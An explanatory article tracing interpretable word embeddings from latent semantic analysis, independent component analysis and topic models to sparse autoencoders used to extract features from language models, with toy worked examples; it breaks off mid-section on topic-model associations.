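# What four decades of interpretable word embeddings teach modern feature extraction

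## What are interpretable word embeddings, and what are they compared with?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A computer program learns the numbers from the texts in which the word occurs, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Each number is the word's score on one dimension. In an interpretable word embedding, the words that score high on a dimension have something in common that a reader can name. Researchers have looked for such dimensions since the late 1980s. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by breaking it into parts that people can understand, and since 2023 they have carried out much the same search inside large language models. Their main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the inner state of a language model through a few active units out of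 many.

Both lines of work start from the same difficulty, which is that a vector can represent a word very well while none of its coordinates means anything to a reader. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) showed this in *SPINE* with GloVe and word2vec, two widely used sets of embeddings with 300 dimensions each. They picked a few words at random, found the dimensions on which each word had its largest values, and listed the other words that scored highest there. For "mathematics" in GloVe, one list ran "intelligence, government, foreign, security" and another "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational". The first dimension was also among the top ones for "internet", and the second was among those for "remote". Yet such vectors had given excellent results in parsing and sentiment analysis.

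The same puzzle appears in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron (a single unit of the network) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page).

### From counts to vectors

Many embeddings begin with a table of how often each word of interest occurs in various contexts. A context can be a whole document or just a neighbouring word. Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) point out in *WordICA* that counts from whole documents bring out topics, while counts from immediate neighbours bring out grammar. The table below gives invented counts of how often six words occur near four context words.

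| | money | pay | water | boat | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| wage | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| bank | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| ferry | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| raft | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| total | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

Raw counts favour common words, which turn up near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure that goes back to Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks at the end of the 1980s, corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) keeps the values above zero and replaces the rest with zero. For a word w and a context c, Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives the formulas as

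PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / ( P(w) · P(c) ) ]

PPMI(w, c) = max( PMI(w, c), 0 )

Here P(w, c) is the count in one cell divided by the grand total, and P(w) and P(c) are the row and column totals divided by the same number.

Two cells with the same count show the effect. "Raft" occurs near "water" twice, so P(w, c) is 2/64. The row total of 4 and the column total of 16 give a chance level of 4/64 × 16/64 = 1/64. The pair is twice as frequent as chance predicts, and log₂ 2 = 1. "Bank" occurs near "pay" twice as well, but "bank" is a commoner word, and its chance level is 16/64 × 16/64 = 4/64. The pair is half as frequent as chance predicts, its PMI is −1, and its PPMI is therefore 0. The same arithmetic fills the whole table:

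| | money | pay | water | boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wage | 0.42 | 1.42 | 0 | 0 |
| bank | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ferry | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| raft | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"River" and "raft" now have identical vectors, although one is twice as common as the other. Another distinction is lost too. "Bank" did occur near "pay", and "loan" never occurred near "boat", but both cells are now 0. Researchers accept the loss for two reasons. *Semantic Composition and Decomposition* (2014) cites experiments by Bullinaria and Levy in which negative values did not help vector models of meaning. Singh adds that if two words each make up a millionth of a text, they would occur together by chance at a rate of one in a trillion, and hardly any collection of text is large enough to show that the true rate is lower.

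A vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero and dense if almost none are. Half of the entries in the toy table are zero, and the share is far higher in tables of realistic size. The rows are trivially readable because each column is named after a context word. But they are also unwieldy (Honkela and colleagues counted 10,000 words in 2,000 contexts), and they represent "money" and "pay" as unrelated columns even though the same words tend to occur near both. Compressing the table to at most a few hundred dense dimensions solves both problems, but it also removes the column names, which were the reader's only clue to what each coordinate stands for.

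### Dictionaries, activations and sparse autoencoders

One way to get readable coordinates back is to use a dictionary, which here means a set of directions whose weighted sums rebuild the data. A dictionary for the toy table could have just two directions. We might label (1, 1, 0, 0) "money matters" and (0, 0, 1, 1) "on the water". Two weights then describe each word in terms a person can follow. "Loan" has a weight of 1 on the money direction and 0 on the water direction, and "river" has the reverse. "Bank" has a weight of 0.29 on each, corresponding to its two senses.

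The description has some error. Rebuilding "bank" from its two entries gives (0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29) instead of (0.58, 0, 0.58, 0), which wrongly links it to "pay" and "boat". More directions would reduce the error. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the data has dimensions, which here means five or more. An overcomplete dictionary can rebuild the same vector in many ways, so another requirement is needed to choose among them. The usual one is sparsity, which means using as few directions as possible for each item.

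Feature extraction in language models reconstructs an activation, the vector that a model computes at one layer, or stage of processing, for one token, a word or piece of a word. A classic word embedding gives "bank" the same vector everywhere, but an activation also depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different vectors in a story about a flood and a story about a mortgage. Like word embeddings, activations are long lists of numbers that work well but whose individual coordinates are often hard to describe. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the mixed neurons arise from superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of them. If that is right, inspecting neurons one by one cannot reveal the concepts, and it is natural to look for an overcomplete dictionary.

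A sparse autoencoder is a method for finding such a dictionary. It takes in an activation, turns it into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero, and rebuilds the activation from that list as closely as it can. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) calls it one of the simplest and most widely explored methods of its kind. Each position in the longer list is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature, meaning one concept a person can recognise, so that a reader can see which few concepts are present at a given token. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each and mostly examined one with 4,096 latents.

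One of those latents is active on text in Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When the researchers forced the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, which suggests that the latent reflects something the model uses and not merely a pattern in the text. They chose this case because a script is a fixed set of characters, so it is easy to check. They contrast it with a latent for text about fantasy games, which has no such simple test.

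### A line of descent

The first well-known method in the series, latent semantic analysis (LSA), was designed to improve document search. Searchers and authors often use different words for the same thing; two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) deals with this by compressing a table of terms and documents into about 100 dimensions, in which a document can lie close to a query that shares no word with it. Deerwester and colleagues did not aim for readable dimensions, and wrote, "We make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors." In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) turned LSA into a theory of how people learn word meanings, and found that it picked up English vocabulary at about the rate of schoolchildren.

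Two alternatives appeared in 2003. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) described each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. The name "topic" invites interpretation, but they added in a footnote that they made "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their use in representing probabilities. The other alternative, whose declared purpose was interpretation, came from Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen. They applied independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components, to the contexts of words, first in *Emergence of linguistic representations by independent component analysis* (2003) and more fully in their 2010 article. In the later article, they described the difficulty of understanding LSA's dimensions as an important problem and presented components that resemble grammatical categories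 as the remedy.

In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell made sparsity an explicit requirement with non-negative sparse embeddings, which forbid negative entries and push most of the others to zero. Subramanian and colleagues explain the appeal of both restrictions by comparing them to how people describe things. Someone asked about Pittsburgh mentions a few properties it has, such as its bridges and erratic weather, but not that it lacks a Statue of Liberty. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to finished embeddings such as GloVe, learning a dictionary of directions in which only a few are active for each item. In 2017, *SPINE* used an autoencoder to turn 300 dense dimensions into 1,000 mostly inactive ones. The lists for "mathematics" now included "mathematical, equations, theory, quantum". In the version made from word2vec, one dimension for "remote" grouped villages and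 another grouped buttons, passwords and keyboards.

In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT, a language model whose vectors for a word vary with the sentence. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and, independently, Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), a study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, acknowledges that this work builds on earlier attempts with neural embeddings.

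Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, fit the whole series into one scheme, which assumes that concepts add up linearly in the vectors, extracts them with a sparse method, then assesses how readable the result is. The scheme suits the sparse methods better than LSA, whose inventors had no interest in assessing readability. Recent work also returns to embeddings. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents as readable vectors for whole texts and places them alongside word counts and topic models. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Landauer and Dumais alongside papers on sparse autoencoders. Citations show that researchers know of the older work, but not that they use its results.

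### Evaluation, stability and cost

One way to compare the generations is by how researchers established that a dimension or latent is readable. Honkela and colleagues compared their components with the grammatical labels that linguists had given to a standard collection of texts. Subramanian and colleagues paid crowd workers to do word intrusion, in which people must spot the one word that does not belong among a dimension's top words. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their training runs, found none that satisfied them, and relied on a combination of signs that included their own inspection. The problem was still open in 2026, when a paper appeared under the title *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

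Another is stability across seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting point of a training run. The matrix method behind LSA has one solution, apart from the order and sign of its dimensions. An autoencoder starts from random values, so a different seed may lead to a different dictionary. If a latent appears in only one run, it is hard to argue that it is one of the parts that make up the language model. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models that differed only in their seed and found the Arabic latent in both, with a correlation of 0.91. They took this kind of agreement as a sign that features exist beyond a single model, but left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Training two autoencoders on the same model is a separate test, and agreement on one conspicuous latent is little evidence about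 the thousands of others.

When Subramanian and colleagues tuned their autoencoder for coherent dimensions, it rebuilt the original embeddings less accurately, and the new vectors did worse in practical tasks. They therefore set a limit on the error and looked for the most coherent dimensions within it. How much this error matters depends on what one is rebuilding. Deerwester and colleagues regarded the counts in their table as an unreliable sample of how people use words, so they did not want a perfect copy, and a good approximation could be better than the original. An activation, by contrast, is exactly what the language model passes on to its next step, so whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild is a part of the computation that stays unexplained.

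## Why do latent semantic analysis and independent component analysis give such different dimensions?

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) and independent component analysis (ICA) can start from the same table and produce the same number of dimensions, but they place the axes by different rules. LSA chooses its first axis to account for as much of the table as possible, its second to account for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. ICA favours directions in which most words score near zero and a few score very high, and a reader can often say what those few words have in common. LSA captures the similarities between words well, but its rule does not make the individual axes easier to interpret.

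### Latent semantic analysis step by step

LSA begins with a table X that has a row for each word, a column for each document, and a count in each cell. Deerwester and colleagues illustrated this with the titles of nine technical memoranda, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory, and the 12 words that occur in more than one title. In larger applications, researchers first reweight the counts. Landauer and Dumais took the logarithm of one plus the count and divided it by the word's entropy. The logarithm dampens the effect of repetition within a document, and the division reduces the weight of words that are spread evenly over many documents, which have high entropy.

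The second step is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the table as a product of three others:

X = T S Dᵀ

T has a row for each word, and D has a row for each document. In both matrices, the columns are at right angles to one another and have length 1. S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values in descending order. A dimension with a larger singular value accounts for more of the table.

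In the third step, truncation, LSA keeps only the k largest singular values and the matching columns of T and D. No table with k dimensions is closer to X in squared error than the product of these truncated matrices. A word's vector is now its row in TS. Truncation also brings the vectors of words that occur in similar documents closer together, even if the words never occur in the same document. In the memoranda example, two dimensions are enough for the query "human computer interaction" to find all five titles on that subject, including two that share no word with the query. Deerwester and colleagues chose k by testing which value gave the best search results.

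SVD works on any table of words and contexts, so the toy table of PPMI values from the previous section can show what the dimensions look like. Without the row for "raft", its singular values are 2.03, 1.98, 0.86 and 0.51. Keeping the first two dimensions gives each of the five words the two scores in the left columns of the table below. The right columns give the scores for the same words after rotating the axes by 45 degrees.

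| | LSA dimension 1 | LSA dimension 2 | turned axis 1 | turned axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.01 |
| wage | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.41 | −0.02 |
| bank | 0.48 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| river | 0.99 | −0.97 | 0.01 | 1.38 |
| ferry | 0.99 | −1.01 | −0.02 | 1.41 |

Both versions arrange the words sensibly, with "loan" next to "wage", "river" next to "ferry", and "bank" between the pairs. But the top words on LSA's first dimension are "loan", "wage", "river" and "ferry", which all have the same score and no obvious meaning in common. The rotated axes are easy to label as money and water.

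LSA produced the unreadable axes because the two subjects take up equal shares of the table, so a mixture of both accounts for slightly more of it than either alone. Putting back the row for "raft", which repeats the row for "river", is enough to make the first dimension about water. "River", "raft" and "ferry" then score about 1.4 on it, while "loan" and "wage" score less than 0.1. Whether an LSA dimension is readable therefore depends on how much of the table each subject fills.

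### What similarity tests leave open

The two halves of the table illustrate a general fact. Let U be a table of word vectors, one per row. The product UUᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of words, and lengths, distances and cosines all follow from these dot products. A rotation is a matrix R for which RRᵀ is the identity matrix I, which changes nothing. If we rotate all the word vectors, then

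(UR)(UR)ᵀ = U R Rᵀ Uᵀ = U I Uᵀ = UUᵀ

"Loan" and "wage" have a dot product of 1.95 before and after the rotation. A rotation in 300 dimensions has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 separate angles, and none of them affects the similarities. SVD produces one set of axes, but success on a similarity test supports only the arrangement of the words, not that set of axes over any other.

In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) applied SVD to counts from a very large collection of web pages. The nearest neighbours of "pear" were all fruits ("mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon"). But the dimension on which "pear" had its largest weight had "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search" at its positive end, and "sound", "need", "s", "species" and "award" at its negative end.

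The best-known test of LSA measured similarity between words. Landauer and Dumais applied LSA to samples from 30,473 articles in an encyclopedia for young students, totaling 4.6 million words, and kept 300 dimensions. They then tested it on 80 retired synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question has one word and four alternatives, and LSA's answer was the alternative whose vector had the highest cosine with the word's vector. It scored 51.5 out of 80 (64.4%), while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 51.6 (64.5%).

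The score depended heavily on the number of dimensions. After a correction for guessing, it was 13% with two or three dimensions, 16% with no compression, and between 45% and 53% in a broad region around 300 dimensions. This is good evidence that compression brings out relations between words that the raw counts obscure. The test can't be used to evaluate the individual dimensions, because every rotation of the 300 axes would have produced the same 51.5 correct answers.

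Later researchers still judged word vectors by similarity. Murphy and colleagues used five behavioural tests. One was the TOEFL questions, two compared cosines with people's ratings of word pairs, and two sorted nouns into classes by cosine distance. Rotating the vectors would not change the results of any of these tests. At its best, SVD did about as well on them as the researchers' own non-negative sparse embedding, a method designed for readable dimensions. To compare the dimensions themselves, they had to ask people.

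Psychologists who used factor analysis, a close relative of SVD, had long rotated their axes. Varimax, their most popular method, rotates the axes until the squared scores on each dimension vary as much as possible, which favours a few large scores and many small ones. In the toy example, it selects the money and water axes. Deerwester and colleagues knew of such rotations but explicitly chose not to use them. In 2017, Sungjoon Park, JinYeong Bak and Alice Oh rotated modern word vectors to make their dimensions readable.

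### How independent component analysis chooses its axes

Engineers developed ICA to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people talking at once in a room with several microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and ICA tries to recover the voices without knowing the weights. Applied to word vectors, ICA treats the embedding's dimensions as the recordings, in the hope that the recovered signals are components of meaning. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) describes the procedure in three steps.

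1. Centre the data, by subtracting from each dimension its average over all words.
2. Whiten the data, by transforming it so that every dimension has a variance of 1 and no two dimensions correlate. Principal component analysis (PCA), which is SVD applied to centred data, can do this.
3. Rotate the whitened data until the scores on each axis are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve.

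Whitening changes the similarities between words because it stretches weak dimensions to the same size as strong ones. But it leaves the choice of rotation open, as in LSA. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so correlations can't help choose one. ICA uses the shape of the distribution instead. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so an axis that mixes several sources usually looks more Gaussian than an axis that follows only one.

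Excess kurtosis measures one way a distribution can differ from a Gaussian (bell curve). For scores y with an average of 0, it is the average of y⁴ divided by the square of the average of y², minus 3. Subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a Gaussian. Sparse scores, with many values near zero and a few extreme ones, have high excess kurtosis.

Suppose that there are two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and an excess kurtosis of K. An axis at angle θ from the first source has the scores

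y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

The variance of y is still 1. Each source has an average fourth power of K + 3, and the cross terms with odd powers average to zero, so the average of y⁴ is

(K + 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 6 cos²θ sin²θ = K(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ) + 3

Subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of K(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is K on the true axes, at 0 and 90 degrees, and K(¼ + ¼) = K/2 at 45 degrees.

Suppose each source is zero 90% of the time and otherwise equal to plus or minus √10 with equal probability. Its variance is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and its average fourth power is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so its excess kurtosis is K = 10 − 3 = 7. An axis halfway between two sources has an excess kurtosis of only 3.5. ICA can therefore find the sources by rotating the axes until the kurtosis peaks, even though the axes are uncorrelated at every angle.

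With Gaussian sources, K is zero, so the formula gives zero at every angle. Other measures would also fail, because two independent Gaussian sources of equual variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every direction, so the original axes can't be found from the data. ICA can recover independent sources, up to their order, sign and scale, only if at most one of them is Gaussian. Under that condition the model is identifiable, meaning that the data determine its parts.

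The guarantee also requires that the sources are independent and that there are no more of them than dimensions. The first requirement often fails. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, noted that the components ICA estimates in practice "are often not at all independent". This is probably true of language, since a word about cars is more likely than most to be about engines too. When the assumption fails, ICA still returns the directions with the most unusual distributions, but there may be no true sources for them to match. The usual algorithm, FastICA, also starts from a random rotation and can return different components from run to run, so researchers use tools such as Icasso to check which ones recur.

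### Independent components of word embeddings

Honkela and colleagues tested the individual axes by comparing their components with the grammatical labels in the Brown corpus of American English. Rotating the axes would not have changed the answer to any synonym question, but it would have spread each grammatical category over many components and ruined the match that Klindt and colleagues report.

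Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to finished embeddings. In 300-dimensional embeddings, one component had "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" among its top words, and another had "cars", "car" and "ferrari". The word "ferrari" also scored high on an Italian component, and "kurosawa" scored high on a film component and a Japan component. Most words needed only a few components.

One study compared four ways of placing the axes, all on whitened vectors, using an automatic version of word intrusion. For each axis, it took the five top words and added an intruder, such as "hamster" among words for operating systems. The score divides the intruder's distance from the top words by the top words' distance from each other, so a score of 1 means the intruder does not stand out at all. ICA scored 1.57, Varimax 1.26, PCA 1.13, and a form of whitening that stays as close as possible to the original axes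 1.04. The vectors are the same apart from rotation, so the differences in score come from which words rank highest on each axis. Because the score uses distances between vectors instead of people's answers, it shows that the top words are close together but doesn't show whether a person could name what they share.

In a second experiment, Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the axes by keeping only the largest few scores of each word, setting the others to zero, and then running the usual analogy and similarity tasks. Different rotations no longer give equal results, because a word concentrated on a few axes loses less than a word spread over all of them. ICA had the highest average performance however many scores they kept.

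"Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA" claims that ICA components are nearly universal. The paper applied ICA separately to embeddings for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, then used translations to pair the components that correlated best. Components for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in all seven languages. PCA produced much weaker matches. ICA components from BERT and from several image models also corresponded to those of ordinary word embeddings.

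The agreement is partial. In a translation test from English into five other languages, the matched ICA components ranked the right word first 19% of the time, compared with 1% for PCA and 85% for a method that learned a mapping from known translations. Yamagiwa and colleagues call ICA comparable to the supervised methods, but this is true for only one of the two they tried, and only after they transformed the embeddings with random rotations and stretches. Those transformations reduced that method's accuracy from 85% to 19% and left ICA's almost unchanged, because whitening undoes the stretches and ICA then finds its own rotation. On a second set of embeddings, which other researchers had already aligned across languages, ICA reached 43%.

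### Independent components of language models

If ICA finds readable axes in embeddings, it might do the same for the activations of a language model, with a fraction of the computation that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, point out that each autoencoder in the public SAE collection Gemma Scope was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and that the whole collection took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. They fitted ICA to one million activations per layer from three small models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

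They also argue that earlier researchers underrated ICA because they had fitted it badly. Their example is the 2023 work of Cunningham and colleagues, which compared SAEs with a standard implementation of FastICA from the software library scikit-learn. Yamagiwa and colleagues had used the same library successfully on word embeddings and on BERT. But activations in current language models include a few tokens with enormously long vectors, which distort the whitening, and a few components that never settle. Liu and Han introduced three remedies:

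- They scaled every activation to length 1 before fitting, so that no token could dominate.
- FastICA normally accepts a result only when every component has stopped moving. If that failed, they accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled, and flagged the rest as unstable.
- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

Plain FastICA met the strict criterion on 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling the data raised the number to 8, and also loosening the criterion raised it to 10, so most of the gain came from scaling.

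These counts make the charge plausible but don't prove it, because Liu and Han did not repeat the earlier comparison with their own fits. We therefore cannot tell how much of ICA's poor showing there was due to poor fitting. A fit can also settle without being correct. The scaled version met the strict criterion on 8 layers with a million activations and on 9 with only 1,000, which is far too few for a reliable estimate when each activation has 768 numbers.

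To test whether the components were readable, annotators examined 50 settled components chosen at random from each model. For each one, they looked at the tokens with the highest scores, wrote a label, and tested it on new sentences. One component labelled "after" scored −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" but only +1.5 when "through" replaced it. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so a large negative score counts as a strong response. The annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence and found no label that worked for 8. A second expert tested the 127 labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The annotators did not label any SAE latents under the same protocol, so these figures cannot be used to compare the readability of the two methods.

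The annotations are relevant to ICA's premise that unusual distributions point to meaningful directions. Six of the eight components without a usable label had an excess kurtosis below 1.5, compared with only one of the 127 with a confident label. The annotators could see the kurtosis as they worked, which may have influenced them.

The link may also arise because kurtosis favours simple features over important ones. Liu and Han found that components with high kurtosis tend to need less of the preceding text before they respond in their usual way (correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). A component that responds to the single word "after", for example, has a very unusual distribution and is very easy to label. ICA also found broader components, including one for the language of video games and one for references back to one of two alternatives.

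The word "bank" shows how components combine. Liu and Han used a short story in which a woman deposits a cheque at a bank and later sits on a grassy bank by a river. In GPT-2 Small's input embeddings, which ignore context, both occurrences have the same components, the strongest of them for banks and mortgages. In later layers, the first "bank" scores high on components for finance, investment and departments. No single component stands for a river bank, but the second "bank" scores high on components for water, places, sitting and body movement.

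Liu and Han compared ICA with SAEs using SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. One test, sparse probing, selects the few components or latents that best separate one class of texts from the others and trains a simple classifier on those alone. ICA came close to the public SAEs on all three models and clearly beat PCA. It also beat the smaller SAE dictionaries that were available for one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

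The other test removes the components most closely tied to one class, such as world news, and checks whether this harms a classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or moderate number of components were removed, but the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better as more were removed. Liu and Han warn against relying on this test alone, citing *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which found that the test's results can depend on its settings.

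Independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find partly the same directions. Liu and Han matched each independent component to the SAE latent with the most similar direction. Among the components sampled for annotation, the median cosine was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, and the best match was 0.75. SAE latents also have less Gaussian distributions than random directions, although SAEs aren't trained for that. Sparse reconstruction and the search for non-Gaussian axes thus seem to respond to some of the same structure, without being interchangeable.

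ICA differs most from an overcomplete dictionary in how many directions it can find. Like LSA, it can return no more directions than the data has dimensions, so at most 768 for a layer of GPT-2 Small, and Liu and Han had to use fewer on the hardest layers. If a network holds many more concepts than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis supposes, no rotation can give each concept its own axis. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a first look that takes little compute and helps decide where training an overcomplete dictionary is worth the extra compute.

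## How does a topic model describe a word?

A topic model describes a word with a list of numbers, each the probability that the word came from a particular topic. It derives these numbers from a simplified account of how documents arise, in which each topic is a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. LSA and ICA instead get a word's numbers by placing axes through a cloud of points.

### How latent Dirichlet allocation generates a document

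Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the model that Blei and colleagues introduced in 2003, assumes that a document comes about in three steps:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, whose draws are lists of proportions that add up to 1.
2. For each position in the document, draw a topic z according to θ.
3. Draw the word at that position from the word probabilities of topic z.

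Nobody writes like this, and the model ignores word order. The model is useful because statisticians can work backwards from the words to the topics that probably produced them.

The invented example below has two topics and the six words from the earlier toy table.

| | money topic | water topic |
|---|---|---|
| loan | 0.35 | 0 |
| wage | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| bank | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| river | 0 | 0.40 |
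| ferry | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| raft | 0 | 0.15 |

Suppose a document draws 60% of its words from the money topic and 40% from the water topic. The probability of "bank" at any position is then 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. The model allows for words with more than one meaning by letting a word belong to several topics.

For a document of N words, the joint probability of the proportions, the topics and the words is

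p(θ, z, w | α, β) = p(θ | α) · ∏ₙ p(zₙ | θ) · p(wₙ | zₙ, β)

Here β is the table of word probabilities, α is the setting of the Dirichlet distribution, and the product runs over the N positions. For the document "loan bank ferry" with the topics money, money and water, the part after p(θ | α) is (0.6 × 0.35) × (0.6 × 0.30) × (0.4 × 0.30) = 0.0045. If "bank" came from the water topic instead, the middle factor would fall from 0.18 to 0.04, so the financial reading is 4.5 times as probable.

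The Dirichlet distribution determines how mixed the documents are. If α is the same for every topic, its density is proportional to

θ₁^(α−1) · θ₂^(α−1) · … · θₖ^(α−1)

With α = 1, all mixtures are equally likely. With two topics and α = 2, an even split has 25 times the density of a split of 99 to 1. With α = 0.5, the 99 to 1 split instead has five times the density of the even one. Values below 1 therefore favour documents with only a few topics. The other proportions become very small but not exactly zero, so this sparsity is weaker than that of a sparse autoencoder.

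This prior acts on documents. A second Dirichlet prior, on the word probabilities of each topic, encourages sparse word vectors, in which only a few topics give the word much probability. Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, recommend 0.01 for this second prior and 50 divided by the number of topics for α, or 0.17 with 300 topics.

### How the topics are inferred

In practice we observe only the words, and computing the exact probabilities of everything else is intractable. Blei and colleagues used variational inference, which replaces the true distribution with a simpler one and adjusts the simpler one to match the true one as closely as possible. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the topics in each document and re-estimating the word probabilities of each topic.

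Steyvers and Griffiths describe another method, Gibbs sampling, which is easier to picture. It starts by giving every word in the collection a topic at random. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each, with a probability proportional to the product of two shares:

- the share of the topic's words, across the collection, that are this same word;
- the share of the document's words that currently belong to the topic.

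Each count excludes the word under consideration and includes a small constant from the prior. The first share makes occurrences of the same word more likely to get the same topic, and the second does this for words in the same document. After many passes, words that tend to occur in the same documents share topics, without any labels.

### From topics to a word vector

The table of word probabilities gives the probability of a word once the topic is known. Bayes' rule turns this around:

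P(z | w) = P(w | z) · P(z) / Σ P(w | z′) · P(z′)

The sum runs over all topics z′. If the two toy topics are equally common, the probability that "bank" comes from the money topic is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, so its vector is (0.75, 0.25). "Loan" has the vector (1, 0), "wage" has (0.86, 0.14), "ferry" has (0.14, 0.86), and both "river" and "raft" have (0, 1). These vectors are word embeddings with one dimension per topic.

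Context changes the probabilities. If "bank" and "ferry" come from the same topic, we multiply their probabilities within each topic, which gives 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 for money and 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 for water. The water topic's probability rises from 0.25 for "bank" alone to 0.67 for the pair.

Like LSA, a topic model approximates a large table by a product of smaller ones. The probability of a word in a document is the sum, over topics, of the topic's probability for the word times the topic's share of the document. Probabilities are never negative, so a topic can only add to the total. LSA's scores can have either sign, and its dimensions often cancel each other. In the two-dimensional LSA of the earlier toy table, the entry for "river" near "money" is 0.06, the sum of 0.40 from the first dimension and -0.34 from the second. The first dimension alone would link rivers to money. In a topic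 model, "river" has no connection with the money topic, so nothing needs to cancel. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) also uses this additive form to derive sparse autoencoders from a continuous relative of LDA.

Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), which Hofmann (1999) proposed as a statistical alternative to LSA, fits each training document's topic proportions freely, whereas LDA draws them from a shared prior. The number of parameters in pLSI therefore grows with the collection, which leads to overfitting, and pLSI has no natural way to assign a probability to a new document.

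The correlated topic model (CTM) replaces LDA's Dirichlet distribution over topic proportions with a logistic normal distribution. It draws a number for each topic from a joint normal distribution, exponentiates the numbers and scales them to add up to 1. Because the numbers can be correlated, the model can learn that documents about genetics are often about disease too, whereas LDA treats the proportions as nearly independent.

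### Can topics capture what distances cannot?

Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, in *Topics in Semantic Representation* (2007), argued that topics are a better model of human word knowledge than points in a space. LSA gives "bank" a single point, which has to lie somewhere between finance and rivers, whereas a topic model lists the word under both. In their results, "characters" appeared in one topic about printing and another about plays.

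Their main evidence came from free association, in which people see a cue word and write down the first word that comes to mind. They fitted LSA and LDA to the same 37,651 passages from school and college reading, and used each to rank the possible responses to 4,471 cues. The most common human response had a median rank of 18 with LDA, 31 with LSA's cosines and 50.5 with raw co-occurrence. LDA also answered more TOEFL synonym questions correctly, 70.5% against LSA's 63.6%, but only 44 questions were usable, so the gap is three questions.

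Griffiths and colleagues put more weight on patterns that distances rule out. The cue "keg" often produces "beer", but "beer" rarely produces "keg", whereas the cosine between two words is the same in both directions. They measured association in the topic model by the probability of one word given another, assuming that both come from the same topic:

P(w₂ | w₁) = Σ P(w₂ | z) · P(z | w₁)

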